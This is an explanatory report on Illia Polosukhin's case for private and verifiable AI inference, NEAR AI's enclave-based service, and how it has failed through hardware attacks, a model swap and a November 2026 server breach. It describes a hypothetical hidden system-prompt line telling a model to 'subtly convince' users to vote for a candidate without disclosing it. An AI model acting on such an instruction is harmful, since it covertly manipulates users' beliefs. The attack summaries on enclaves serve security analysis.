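# Illia Polosukhin on confidential computing and verifiable AI

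## Why does Polosukhin say AI needs proof instead of promises?

Illia Polosukhin, a computer scientist and entrepreneur from Ukraine, co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others. That 2017 Google paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. According to a 2024 profile by NBC Chicago, he may have built the first transformer, at his desk after a lunchtime discussion. He left Google in 2017 and founded NEAR AI with Alex Skidanov to teach machines to write code. For training data, they paid computer science students in developing countries a few cents at a time, but getting the money to them was the hard part. As he tells it in *User-Owned AI*, a September 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, students in China had no bank accounts, and Ukrainian law then made people sell half of any dollars they received. A blockchain, a ledger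 that many independent computers keep and check together, looked like a way to pay anyone anywhere. None was fast and cheap enough for such small sums, so they built their own, which they expected to take six months. The NEAR blockchain opened in October 2020. Polosukhin began rebuilding an AI team in 2022 and 2023, when language models had started to do what he had expected of them in 2017.

Polosukhin, now chief executive of NEAR AI, argues that people can trust AI only if they can check which model ran and who could see their data. NEAR AI sells a service meant to let them check both.

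A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Most people use models on somebody else's machines. The company running the model usually places a system prompt before the conversation, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language that the user does not normally see.

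Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it. The data is held in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an isolated, memory-encrypted area of a processor that the host system cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which code it has loaded there. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes attestations as certificates that a client can check before sending a prompt and an auditor can review afterwards. In private inference, the service's operator cannot read the prompt or the answer. Verifiable inference provides evidence of which model and code produced the answer.

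### The argument

Polosukhin makes his case mostly in interviews, and loosely. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. An assistant becomes really helpful only when it has nearly all of a person's context: mail, notes, meetings, finances. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, the assistant he looks forward to is one that helps because "it will know everything about you".
2. A company that holds this context can leak it, use it for its own ends or have to hand it over. The same interview mentions leaked chats and companies that report users' chats to the police. Bankless' *AI, Surveillance, & the Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a podcast interview from June, adds the danger of a government that owns the company.
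3. AI is becoming the interface through which people reach computers, information and one another, so a hidden line in a system prompt could steer what they believe. He says this most plainly in Bankless' *Why AI Agents Are Still Useless (And What Fixes Them)* (2026), from March.
4. Users cannot check what a company promises. In AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation held that same month, he sums up the promise not to train on a business customer's data as "trust me, bro".

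He concludes that hardware and cryptography must supply the guarantee, since a company's word cannot.

The premise about context holds better for some uses than others. Polosukhin's example in March was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer on its owner's behalf. He thought such agents disappointed people partly because nobody dared give them the access a real employee would have. But when the hosts of Bankless pressed him, he named another bottleneck, the amount of text a model can keep in view at once, and compared the agents to the hero of *Memento*, who keeps losing his memory. Withheld data is thus one of several causes. Some people also have little to withhold. Polosukhin jokes that people insist on the best model and then ask it how to cook soup, and he told Bankless in June that the general consumer "just doesn't care". NEAR AI aims instead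 at small and medium-sized firms and at professionals, above all in finance, law, medicine and cryptocurrency. A lawyer who wants an assistant to read a client's file, for example, has the problem he describes.

Polosukhin gives examples of what companies may do with the data by accident, out of self-interest or under compulsion. As an example of an accident, he says OpenClaw sends everything, including its owner's passwords and access keys, to the model provider, so they end up in the provider's logs. He worries about self-interest more on behalf of businesses, because a firm that makes its decisions through an AI service may be teaching the provider how to replace it. This fear is slightly at odds with his remark to the AlphaGrowth audience that most user data is "not that interesting" for training any more, because laboratories rely increasingly on synthetic data.

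There is good outside evidence that AI providers leak data, and some of it involves providers that had already adopted confidential computing. Miller describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Someone did, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based private inference and which NEAR AI had named as a launch partner in December 2025. In November 2026 an intruder got into a NEAR AI server and could have watched requests running in confidential mode, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026).

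### The hidden line in the system prompt

Polosukhin's most frequent example concerns elections. In September 2025 he described an experiment that anyone can try. A user asks ChatGPT to subtly persuade them, while discussing something else, to vote for a candidate they dislike, and then carries on with the conversation. The model will begin to shift its emphasis, he says. A company could put the same instruction where the user never sees it. Six months later he said that OpenAI could change its system prompt today to favour a candidate, telling the model to "subtly convince the user" and never to mention the instruction.

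Polosukhin's explanation of why a company would do this draws on his years at Google. Teams there tested whether new features made more money, and engineers won promotion by launching features, so they learned to build what made money. A partial answer might earn more than a complete one, because the user would search again and see more advertisements. He does not think AI products have reached this point, though he expects advertising to push them towards it. He said in March that AI will manipulate people "mostly because other people want it"; he is not talking about a machine with aims of its own.

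The experiment only illustrates how a company could use a model to steer voters. Models follow instructions, and users do not see all of them. Polosukhin offers no case of a company that has done this and no measurement of how many votes it would move. But his argument depends only on users being unable to tell if it happened, which is true of most commercial services.

Users also can't see which model is answering them. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, brought up a complaint then circulating that Anthropic's Claude seemed less capable at some hours than at others. Users suspected Anthropic of serving a compressed version. The company denied it, and nobody outside could verify who was right. In June 2026 Polosukhin raised a newer complaint, saying that Anthropic's new model Fable 5 passed some questions about cryptography and biology to an older model, and that this was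 not very clear at first.

Erik Voorhees, founder of the AI service Venice, appeared with Polosukhin in March and said that Venice had never stored its users' prompts but had no way to prove it. An honest company in that position can't show users that it differs from a dishonest one, which seems a better argument for proof than any suspicion about OpenAI.

People rely on promises they cannot check when they give their secrets to banks and doctors, and they count on law, audits and the fear of lawsuits to protect them. In its launch post, NEAR AI (2025) dismisses policies, contracts and certifications as mere signals, which one misconfiguration or one insider can break. They can indeed break, but so can hardware, so this alone is not a reason to prefer it. That would depend on how often and how badly each kind of protection fails, which neither Polosukhin nor his company compares. The company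 is more careful when it describes its service, saying that customers can confirm the model and the code instead of relying "only" on a provider's promises.

### Two guarantees

Polosukhin usually discusses privacy and verifiability together, since the same hardware is supposed to provide both, but he distinguishes between them: "Privacy is part of this, but the other part is the model itself." A service could hide every prompt from its own staff and still have a secret line about the election in its system prompt. Another could publish its model and system prompt, prove that it had used them, and still keep a copy of every conversation. Polosukhin's technical example of the second case is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computer did a calculation correctly. Such a proof can show which model ran, but whoever ran it has still seen the data.

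The need for context and the danger of leaks are reasons to want private inference, but they have no bearing on whether the model is the one advertised. The danger of steering is a reason to want verifiable inference, and it would remain even if nobody leaked anything. The complaint about unverifiable promises is the only premise that applies to both. A hospital worried about patient records might reasonably pay for privacy and care little about hidden persuasion, while an election regulator might have the opposite priorities.

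Polosukhin's clearest statement on whether these guarantees are necessary, sufficient or both is in NEAR AI's launch announcement of 3 December 2025: "Privacy and verifiability are required to maximize available AI context". This claims only that the guarantees are necessary if people are to hand over as much context as possible, which is narrower than the slogans suggest. Even then, the company concedes in its launch post that an organisation running a model on its own machines "avoids the risk", though doing so requires heavy investment and specialist staff. Polosukhin would like assistants to run locally too, but thinks a personal device cannot do all the work. His claim is therefore best read as being about rented AI, where users need proof of what happens on another party's computer.

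Polosukhin is confident that proof is enough to trust a single run of a model. He told Labenz that the user of an attested service has "a guarantee of the execution" and that nobody can add extra prompts. The press release promises customers "total confidence" that their data stayed private. Both statements depend on the hardware makers being trustworthy, as he acknowledges elsewhere. He claims much less about whether the AI as a whole deserves trust. TWIML AI's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin* (2025) presents verified inference as one part of a three-part approach, alongside open training and formal checks on what agents do. He calls the larger goal user-owned AI, and in *User-Owned AI is NEAR* he presents it as an alternative to closed, centralised companies. By June 2026 he was defining user ownership as privacy, verifiability and alignment, with alignment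 meaning that the system acts on behalf of its user.

### Nationalisation and the NEAR token

In 2026 Polosukhin extended the argument to politics. At the Venice event on 20 March, he called the nationalisation of AI companies a real possibility. He reasoned that a government that feels threatened first tries to regulate, but AI moves too fast for regulation, so taking over the companies is quicker. He called private and decentralised AI "the only alternative" and said it would even protect the companies, because a government would gain little by seizing them once everybody had their own AI. In June, after a US export order had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily, he told Bankless that he had expected full nationalisation. If a state owned the assistants, he argued, it would have every conversation and therapy session in one place and could change the system prompt without anyone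 noticing.

Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, speculating about nationalization too. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects state control to grow through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls. The Fable 5 episode fits Kalash's account better than Polosukhin's because the government took a model off the market without owning any of the company.

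Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose the public ownership that Polosukhin fears. They believe, much as he does, that the pursuit of money drew laboratories with public-spirited founders away from their purpose. Polosukhin's remedy is that OpenAI "should have launched a token", a tradable digital asset that would have raised the capital and made OpenAI's users its owners.

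Polosukhin's argument does not fully support his phrase "the only alternative". Private AI would have to operate under the same governments, and Voorhees, sitting beside him, predicted that they would not permit it once it grew. It would also need computing capacity, and Polosukhin himself complained in June that three or four companies were buying nearly all the new supply, which left little for a decentralised network to pool.

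Polosukhin has a good deal to gain if people believe him. NEAR AI charges for the private inference he recommends, and the Venice event promoted a product that runs on it. The launch post also says that growing AI workloads should create sustained demand for the NEAR blockchain's services, with the NEAR token at the centre of that economy. When Bankless asked him whether tighter government restrictions were good for NEAR, he answered "in a way, yes".

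None of this makes the premises false, and companies with no stake in the token have been moving in the same direction. Polosukhin predicted in March that the leading laboratories would adopt secure enclaves one way or another. Miller reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published white papers on private inference, and in November 2026 OpenAI said it was testing private inference.

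## How does NEAR AI's private inference work, and what does its proof show?

NEAR AI's own service went on sale in December 2025. It combines two kinds of protected hardware. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turn a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger one, into an enclave. A confidential mode in NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) extends the protection to these chips, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. Suppose a pregnant woman asks the service whether she can keep taking her epilepsy drug.

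### The path of a prompt

Her device encrypts the question before sending it. The simplest arrangement uses TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. According to NEAR's developer guide, the TLS connection ends inside an enclave rather than at the machine that distributes incoming traffic. This enclave is a gateway that forwards the question to another enclave, which holds the model. For more protection, a program can also encrypt the question with the public key of the model's enclave, so that even the gateway handles only encrypted text. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) explains that the model's enclave generates the matching private key itself, that no copy exists elsewhere, and that a restart destroys it.

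So far, only the woman can read her question. The hardware's owner and NEAR AI both see encrypted traffic. NEAR AI also has to know which account sent the request and how long it was, because customers identify themselves with an access key and pay by the token, a word fragment that models read and write.

The question becomes readable again inside the TDX machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, so the host's owner can't read the question by inspecting the memory. NEAR AI's staff can't read it either, unless the code in the enclave gives them a way in. The virtual machine then passes the question to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the data is encrypted as it crosses through buffers in unprotected memory, and that the GPU releases its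 session keys only after its attestation has passed. If the model runs on several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic between them.

The virtual machine encrypts the answer for the woman's device, which decrypts it. If everything works, nobody else has read either message. The one documented exception is the web search tool that NEAR AI gives its models. According to NEAR AI's verification toolkit, a set of programs for checking the service, the search query leaves the enclave and goes to Brave's search engine. If the model looked up the drug, Brave would see the query, though it would come from NEAR AI's machine and not from hers.

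### What the user can check

All this encryption would be useless if the computer at the other end were an ordinary server posing as an enclave. Attestation exists to rule that out. The toolkit and the developer guide describe a check that goes roughly like this:

1. The user's program picks a long random number and asks the service for an attestation that contains it. This stops anyone from replaying an old one.
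2. It receives two signed reports. It checks Intel's signature on the report about the TDX machine and sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a verdict.
3. Intel's report contains a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of what the machine loaded. NEAR AI supplies a manifest, a list of the software packages it says are running. The program computes the manifest's fingerprint and compares it with the measured one.
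4. Each package in the manifest has a fingerprint of its own. With it the user can look up in a public log who built the package and from which source code.
5. Intel's report also identifies a signing key held in the enclave. The enclave uses it to sign fingerprints of the question and the answer, so the user can tell that the answer came from that enclave and that nobody altered it on the way.

Comparing the manifest with the measurement shows that NEAR AI has described its software accurately. It doesn't show that the software is harmless, or that anyone has reviewed this version. The toolkit checks only that each package has an entry in the public log, and leaves the user to read the entry.

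A stricter program compares the evidence with a list fixed in advance. Docs.rs' *bitrouter-attestation 1.0.0-alpha.17*, a checker for NEAR AI's service, requires approved software, approved firmware and current security patches. According to comments in its code, a machine with a known vulnerability would pass without the patch test. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that retests such services daily, recorded a related gap in NEAR AI's gateway in May 2026. The gateway checked that each model server was a genuine, up-to-date TDX machine, but NEAR AI had not filled in the gateway's list of approved software, so a genuine enclave running other code would have passed. The registry rated NEAR AI favourably only for customers whose own program includes such a list, as hermes-agent does.

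### Is it the right model?

The toolkit is described as verifying the "exact model version", but none of its listed steps takes a fingerprint of the weights. The steps cover the manifest, which names a package for running the model. The measurement also covers the model if that package contains the weights or code that rejects any others, but not if it loads whatever weights the operator has put on a disk. Operators often store a large model's weights separately because they can run to hundreds of gigabytes. A user would have to read the package's code to find out which case applies.

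On 5 May 2026 hermes-agent requested the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and received Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from a different developer. It detected the swap because it compares the model name in the attestation with the name it requested. The cause may have been innocent. Error messages in the registry mention model "aliases", so perhaps NEAR AI was redirecting requests for a model it had retired. Still, Polosukhin had told The Cognitive Revolution that customers of an attested service would not have to wonder whether somebody had quietly given them a worse model, and the attestation exposed this swap only to programs that checked the name.

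### Intel's separate check

Until August 2026, NEAR AI was the main verifier of its own enclaves, as it admitted when it announced a remedy (NEAR AI, 2026). It now sends the evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel runs, and customers receive a token signed by Intel. Other software can act on this token; for example, a key service can refuse to release a decryption key without one. A hospital can also show the token to an auditor, who then doesn't have to take NEAR AI's word or consult a cryptographer.

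The token adds less to the scheme's security. NEAR AI already published the raw reports, which anyone could check, and its customers already had to trust Intel. The token certifies that the TDX machine is genuine and matches Intel's expected values, but a genuine machine could still run software that keeps a log of prompts. Intel also does not independently check the GPU by default. According to its documentation, its service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's findings into the token.

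### What the user must still trust

The toolkit and Voorhees both leave out some of what users must trust. The toolkit lists only Intel and NVIDIA. In March 2026, when Venice launched models that run on NEAR AI's system, Voorhees went further and said that users "can just trust math".

The chip makers must design their chips correctly and protect the keys they use to certify them, because anyone who obtained such a key could certify a fake enclave. Polosukhin concedes that NVIDIA's key management has to be right. He worries less about attacks on the chips, which he thinks would cost a great deal and expose only random requests, such as someone asking which cat to pick. But in the same interview he proposed sending each request to the closest available machine, which would let an attacker get a less random sample by installing a machine near a hospital, for example.

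The enclave contains a lot of code, which must be free of serious mistakes. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that TDX requires trust in an entire operating system and its services, whereas SGX, another Intel technology, can confine the enclave to one application and a minimal supporting library. A measurement identifies the code but can't show whether it has flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that undermined the privacy of WhatsApp's confidential AI feature, all of which Meta fixed. The auditors warn that any input the measurement leaves out can become a vulnerability.

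The woman with the epilepsy drug probably doesn't run the toolkit herself, so she also has to trust the website or app she uses. It sees her question before encryption and the answer after decryption, and it tells her whether the check succeeded. A dishonest app could display a green tick and keep a copy of her conversation. NanoGPT offers confidential models from other providers, and its documentation, *TEE Verification*, warns customers that readable text may exist at gateways outside the enclave.

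### Closed models are only anonymised

NEAR AI also offers models whose weights are secret. NEAR AI (2026) advertised ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with "zero visibility to providers", which can't be literally true. The gateway runs in an enclave and can conceal who is asking, but OpenAI's model runs on machines outside NEAR AI's enclaves and has to process a question's text to answer it. NEAR AI's documentation limits the promise that nobody can see the data to "TEE-hosted models". The developer guide also separates "private" from "anonymised" models, and in AlphaGrowth's transcript Polosukhin calls the closed ones "kind of anonymized between all the users".

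Anonymity helps someone asking a general question about a drug, but it does little for a lawyer who pastes in a contract that names the client.

### Brave and Venice

At its launch NEAR AI named three customers: Brave Nightly, the test version of the Brave browser, the robotics company OpenMind, and Phala. It said that these platforms together served over 100 million users, a figure that counts all their users, whatever they use the platforms for. Venice followed in March 2026. Raptor Group's *Venice is now verifiably private with NEAR AI* describes the private text and image models as an option for Venice's users, and Voorhees said that people don't need them for every question. In May the registry tested four of Venice's encrypted models. One, which ran on NEAR AI's system, passed the automated checks, two did not respond in time, and one had no attestation. By August NEAR AI was also listing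 the Government of Bermuda as a user.

### The decentralised design

In March 2025 Polosukhin presented a more ambitious plan, Decentralized Confidential Machine Learning (DCML), at an NVIDIA conference. Model developers earn nothing from their weights if they publish them, but to keep them secret they need a computing company that won't steal them. Polosukhin says they also usually have to commit to two years of capacity before they know how many customers will come. NEAR AI's *Decentralized Confidential Machine Learning* proposes that developers upload encrypted weights that only an enclave can decrypt. The enclave also enforces payment by requiring each request to carry proof that the user has paid, and the developer and the hardware owner share the money.

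A user learns less from verification when a model's weights are hidden. She can in principle study an open-weight model, but if the weights are encrypted, she can verify only that the same model answered her today and yesterday.

Polosukhin argues that hardware owners wouldn't need vetting because they would see neither weights nor prompts, so anyone with the right chips could join. This is the riskiest part of the plan, because attestation shows what code a machine is running but not where the machine is, and chip makers don't promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to it. In a large data centre, guards and contracts cover that gap, but in an open network the owner may be the attacker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that most of the blockchain world, including Ritual, has ignored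 a structural gap in attestation.

An enclave also can't prevent its owner from switching it off. NEAR AI's *Announcing Proof of Response* (2025) describes a protocol for this problem. In its example, Alice sends a request to a provider, Sarah, through the relayers Bob, Charlie and David. Each link has a declared speed, and neighbours keep a payment channel open between them. Bob must send Alice either Sarah's signed answer or proof that a link on the route has broken. Until he does, he pays Alice a small sum for each interval of delay, say 200 milliseconds, and collects the same sum from Charlie, who collects it from David. If Sarah doesn't answer, David has no reason to keep paying, so he cuts his link to her. Alice can repeat the request by other routes until the whole network has cut Sarah off. The protocol establishes that an answer arrived, but relies on the enclaves to ensure that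 the answer is correct.

Every new version of the software has a new measurement, and somebody has to declare which measurements are legitimate. If NEAR AI can approve one privately, its customers have to trust NEAR AI again. A blockchain can make these approvals public. Polosukhin describes it as a root of trust, on which the other checks depend, and wants developers to announce there which model they have released. Part of this existed by May 2026. According to the registry, NEAR AI publicly logged each change of approved software, though on a blockchain called Base rather than its own. The entry for the key service, which supplies enclaves with keys, was still empty, so nobody could confirm from the chain which root key was the right one. A public log also can't stop a customer from using a bad upgrade. That takes a program that refuses new versions until someone has reviewed them, as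 hermes-agent does.

### What the alternatives cost

Polosukhin calls enclaves a pragmatic middle ground, mainly because of their speed. Chrapek and colleagues tested them on Intel processors and on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, used a machine with eight newer B200 GPUs and varied only whether confidential mode was on. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent estimate for zero-knowledge proofs.

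| Method | Polosukhin's figure, 2025 | Other figures | Hides the prompt from the operator? | Lets the user check the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (TEE) | 1–5% overhead | 4–8% on H100 (Chrapek and colleagues); 1–3% on B200 if well configured, 30–40% if not (Asad and Grunseid) | Yes, if the hardware and code are sound | Yes, on the same condition |
| Zero-knowledge proof | about 1,000 times slower | thousands of times slower (Pal and colleagues) | No | Yes |
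| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1,000–10,000 times slower | up to 10,000 times slower (Chrapek and colleagues) | Yes | Not by itself |

The measurements support his figure for enclaves, but only for tuned software. In confidential mode, each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of a language model as 181 separate commands, and it took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When they bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Training took 10 to 13 per cent longer in their tests, which matters for DCML because the plan includes training. NEAR AI reported 5 to 10 per cent added latency in its launch post.

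Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so the user doesn't have to trust any chip to keep the data secret. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues considered it hopeless for language models because even simple image-recognition networks took minutes to give an answer. If a model that normally produces 50 tokens a second ran 10,000 times slower, a 100-token answer would take over five hours. Polosukhin also called this method verifiable, but it isn't on its own. Chrapek and colleagues note that it doesn't protect integrity, so a server could run the wrong calculation on the encrypted data without the user knowing.

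Polosukhin said of zero-knowledge proofs, "You don't get privacy from it." He is right about rented AI, since the company that runs the model still sees the prompt. But the claim is too broad in general, because a zero-knowledge proof can hide information from the person who checks it. A company could prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights, and a person who ran a model at home could prove the result to others without revealing the input.

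Pal and colleagues found a way to verify a model that takes less computation. The user hides three extra tokens at random places in the encrypted prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the rest of it, and compares the model's raw output for them with stored values. The method depends on privacy, because a provider that can't tell which tokens are the extra ones can't treat them differently. In tests on small models, a single step of further training shifted these values by at least 471 units, while runs of the unaltered model differed by at most 11. The method often misses a provider that skips one token at random, but a test like this could in principle show which weights an enclave has loaded.

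### Engineers who cannot look

At the Venice event, Polosukhin said that confidential computing makes failures harder to diagnose, a problem that benchmarks don't measure. GPUs and every layer of software above them break down constantly, he said. An ordinary company records everything to find the fault. His engineers may learn that a request failed, perhaps because the machine ran out of memory, but they don't know what the prompt was and have to guess. NVIDIA's tools don't help much because, as Asad and Grunseid report, detailed profiling is turned off in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data.

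Polosukhin suggested putting an AI agent inside the enclave to study failures. Users would have to trust the agent as part of the code, and its reports would be another way for private text to leak. Letting engineers into the enclave would be simpler. In May 2026 the registry found that a group of models on RedPill, which used Phala's system, ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in remotely. The measurement included the script that made this possible, but no check on the customer's side could prevent the operator from logging in.

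## How have these guarantees failed?

An enclave can fail because of its chip, the code inside it or the systems around it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on the chips, but the intruders of June and November 2026 got in through software.

### Attacks on the memory

Polosukhin expects attacks on the chips to cost far more than the random requests they might expose are worth. In September 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that features on these chips measure about two nanometres, so tampering with one would mean working almost at the level of atoms. He said the cost would be "extremely high", but that he wasn't a hardware specialist and couldn't estimate it. When NEAR AI announced DCML, its planned open network of enclaves, in March 2025, it acknowledged that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use, were possible, but called them "an addressable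 problem".

By the end of October, researchers had published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory to observe or redirect the encrypted data passing between them. None of the attacks alters the processor itself.

| Attack | Memory type | Protected hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | about $50 | access to protected memory |
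| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | keys, including those behind Intel's attestations |

The Hacker News (2025) described the first of these. The third matters most for NEAR AI, whose service runs on TDX. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works. On Intel's and AMD's server processors, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value. Someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can therefore work out which encrypted values stand for which data. The researchers used this to recover a certification key from an Intel machine with every security update. With the key, they could sign an attestation for any software on any computer, including one with no enclave.

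The researchers defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its chip. They presented a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran work on an unprotected GPU while the checks passed. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX, and said they could break TDX's guarantees for everything that relied on it. NEAR AI's system is also built on dstack, according to Miller.

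An attacker doesn't need to alter a two-nanometre chip, though Polosukhin may well be right that doing so is ruinously expensive. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching memory at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues watched memory using second-hand parts and simple tools. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes but also requires the attacker to have compromised the core of the machine's operating system.

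An attack could expose more than a few random questions. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain whose machines all share one master key. By breaking into a single machine's enclave, they obtained that key and with it the private data of the whole network. In DCML, an attacker could target the developers' encrypted models, using a fake enclave with a convincing attestation to request a decryption key and keep the model. Such a model could be valuable. In the same interview, Labenz mentioned an estimate of $160 million for training the one NEAR was planning, though Polosukhin said the figure was falling.

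### Nobody plans to fix it

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that it does not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a mitigation. NVIDIA learned of the attack in June 2025 and acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

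Intel told the researchers that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted such attacks because it encrypted the same data differently each time. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of its performance. Polosukhin favors enclaves for their speed, which therefore comes partly from weaker encryption.

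After WireTap, Phala announced that it was giving up SGX for TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Within weeks, TEE.fail had defeated both. Phala (2025) then told customers that they didn't need to do anything, because its machines were in data centres with biometric locks, video surveillance and tamper-evident hardware, which left "no feasible path" for the attack. These measures are a reasonable defence against outside intruders, but a weaker one against insiders. KU Leuven (2025), the university where researchers developed Battering RAM, warned that maintenance staff or a government's surveillance agency could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

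### Why an open network is more exposed

Guards make it hard to attach an interposer to a machine in a large data centre. In a network that anyone's hardware may join, the attacker can buy a suitable machine and attach the interposer at home. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the attacker has as the machine's owner. The machine then passes the network's attestation check and starts receiving work.

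The obvious remedy is to check who has custody of the machine as well as what it is running. Phala said it was working with NEAR AI and Intel on such a check, called Proof-of-Cloud, which accepts only listed processors in verified data centres. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it manages. A user's program would compare this number with the one in the attestation, a check that took about five milliseconds in tests. An attacker who had extracted a key from a processor at home could not pose as a listed machine, because Intel's certificates tie each key to the chip it came from. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors.

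All these schemes bring back the vetting that Polosukhin hoped to avoid, because somebody has to decide whose machines belong on the list. Sakurai suggests that a blockchain community could do so as well as a cloud company could, but its members would have to inspect buildings and staff, and no certificate can replace that inspection. The scheme also assumes that nobody can tamper with the listed machines. A network could still have many owners under such rules, but they would probably not include a person with one good GPU at home.

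### Reading prompts without touching the machine

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access, so guards cannot prevent it. The attacker is a malicious host, which TDX should keep out. Before a language model can read a prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table. TDX encrypts the table, but the host still manages the machine's memory and shares its processor's caches, so it can infer which parts of the table the tokeniser is consulting. From a single recording of these look-ups, the researchers reconstructed the user's prompt with an average similarity to the original of 91.5 per cent for the model Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3.

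The tests used small virtual machines with one virtual processor each, so a busy commercial server might be harder to read. However, the preparation would not much deter an attacker who controlled the host. *OTRO* (2026), which studies defences against such attacks, notes that the attacker has to locate the table only once and can then read prompts until the program restarts.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. Hornetz and colleagues partly agree. They built a tokeniser whose use of memory doesn't depend on the text, and they consider the slowdown acceptable, but they say only new hardware can close the underlying leaks completely. Google's earlier security review of TDX excluded leaks of this type. NEAR AI was therefore partly right to call side channels addressable. The tokeniser can be fixed, but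 the service has to install the fix, and a customer who wants to be sure has to find it in the software that the attestation identifies.

### NEAR AI's breach

The intruder who broke into NEAR AI between 6 and 8 November 2026 used none of this. They got in through SGLang, an open-source program that NEAR AI runs inside its enclaves to serve models. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights can be made to run code, so it should require a password. Miller found that NEAR AI had never configured one. NEAR AI's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, should still have kept strangers out, but a second bug, in the proxy itself, let the intruder through.

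Once inside the server, the intruder could move on to other systems. NEAR AI disclosed the following losses the day after it ended:

- The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some plan and balance information for about 100 users of Private Chat, a product the company had already retired.
- Eighteen AI agents on an old system, which ran outside any enclave, lost their chat histories, settings and logs.
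- Logs exposed the access keys of two business customers.
- On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

The company found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It does not say how many confidential requests passed through the server that day, or whether the intruder looked at any.

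The last item is the most serious for Polosukhin's argument because the confidential requests were inside the enclave, where the hardware was working as designed. NEAR AI says confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment", but when it launched the product eleven months earlier, it promised "total confidence" without that exception. The agents were outside the enclave, so we can learn little about enclaves from their loss, except that a company selling them may not use them everywhere.

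Even a careful customer would probably not have noticed the intrusion. The intruder exploited software that NEAR AI itself had loaded, so the attestation would still have correctly identified the server, which was missing a password, and the customer's program would have sent the prompt.

Polosukhin had anticipated this kind of trouble in September 2025, when he told Labenz that newly discovered software flaws would multiply. He said a service that takes private data should be able to prove both that it ran a particular program and that the program would not leak the data. The second proof requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves as intended, which he described as a longer-term research project. NEAR AI went on sale with the first kind of proof and ordinary open-source software.

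NEAR AI repaired SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. It now says it will examine the inference software and the services around the enclave as rigorously as the enclave itself.

### Phala's breach and the planted secrets

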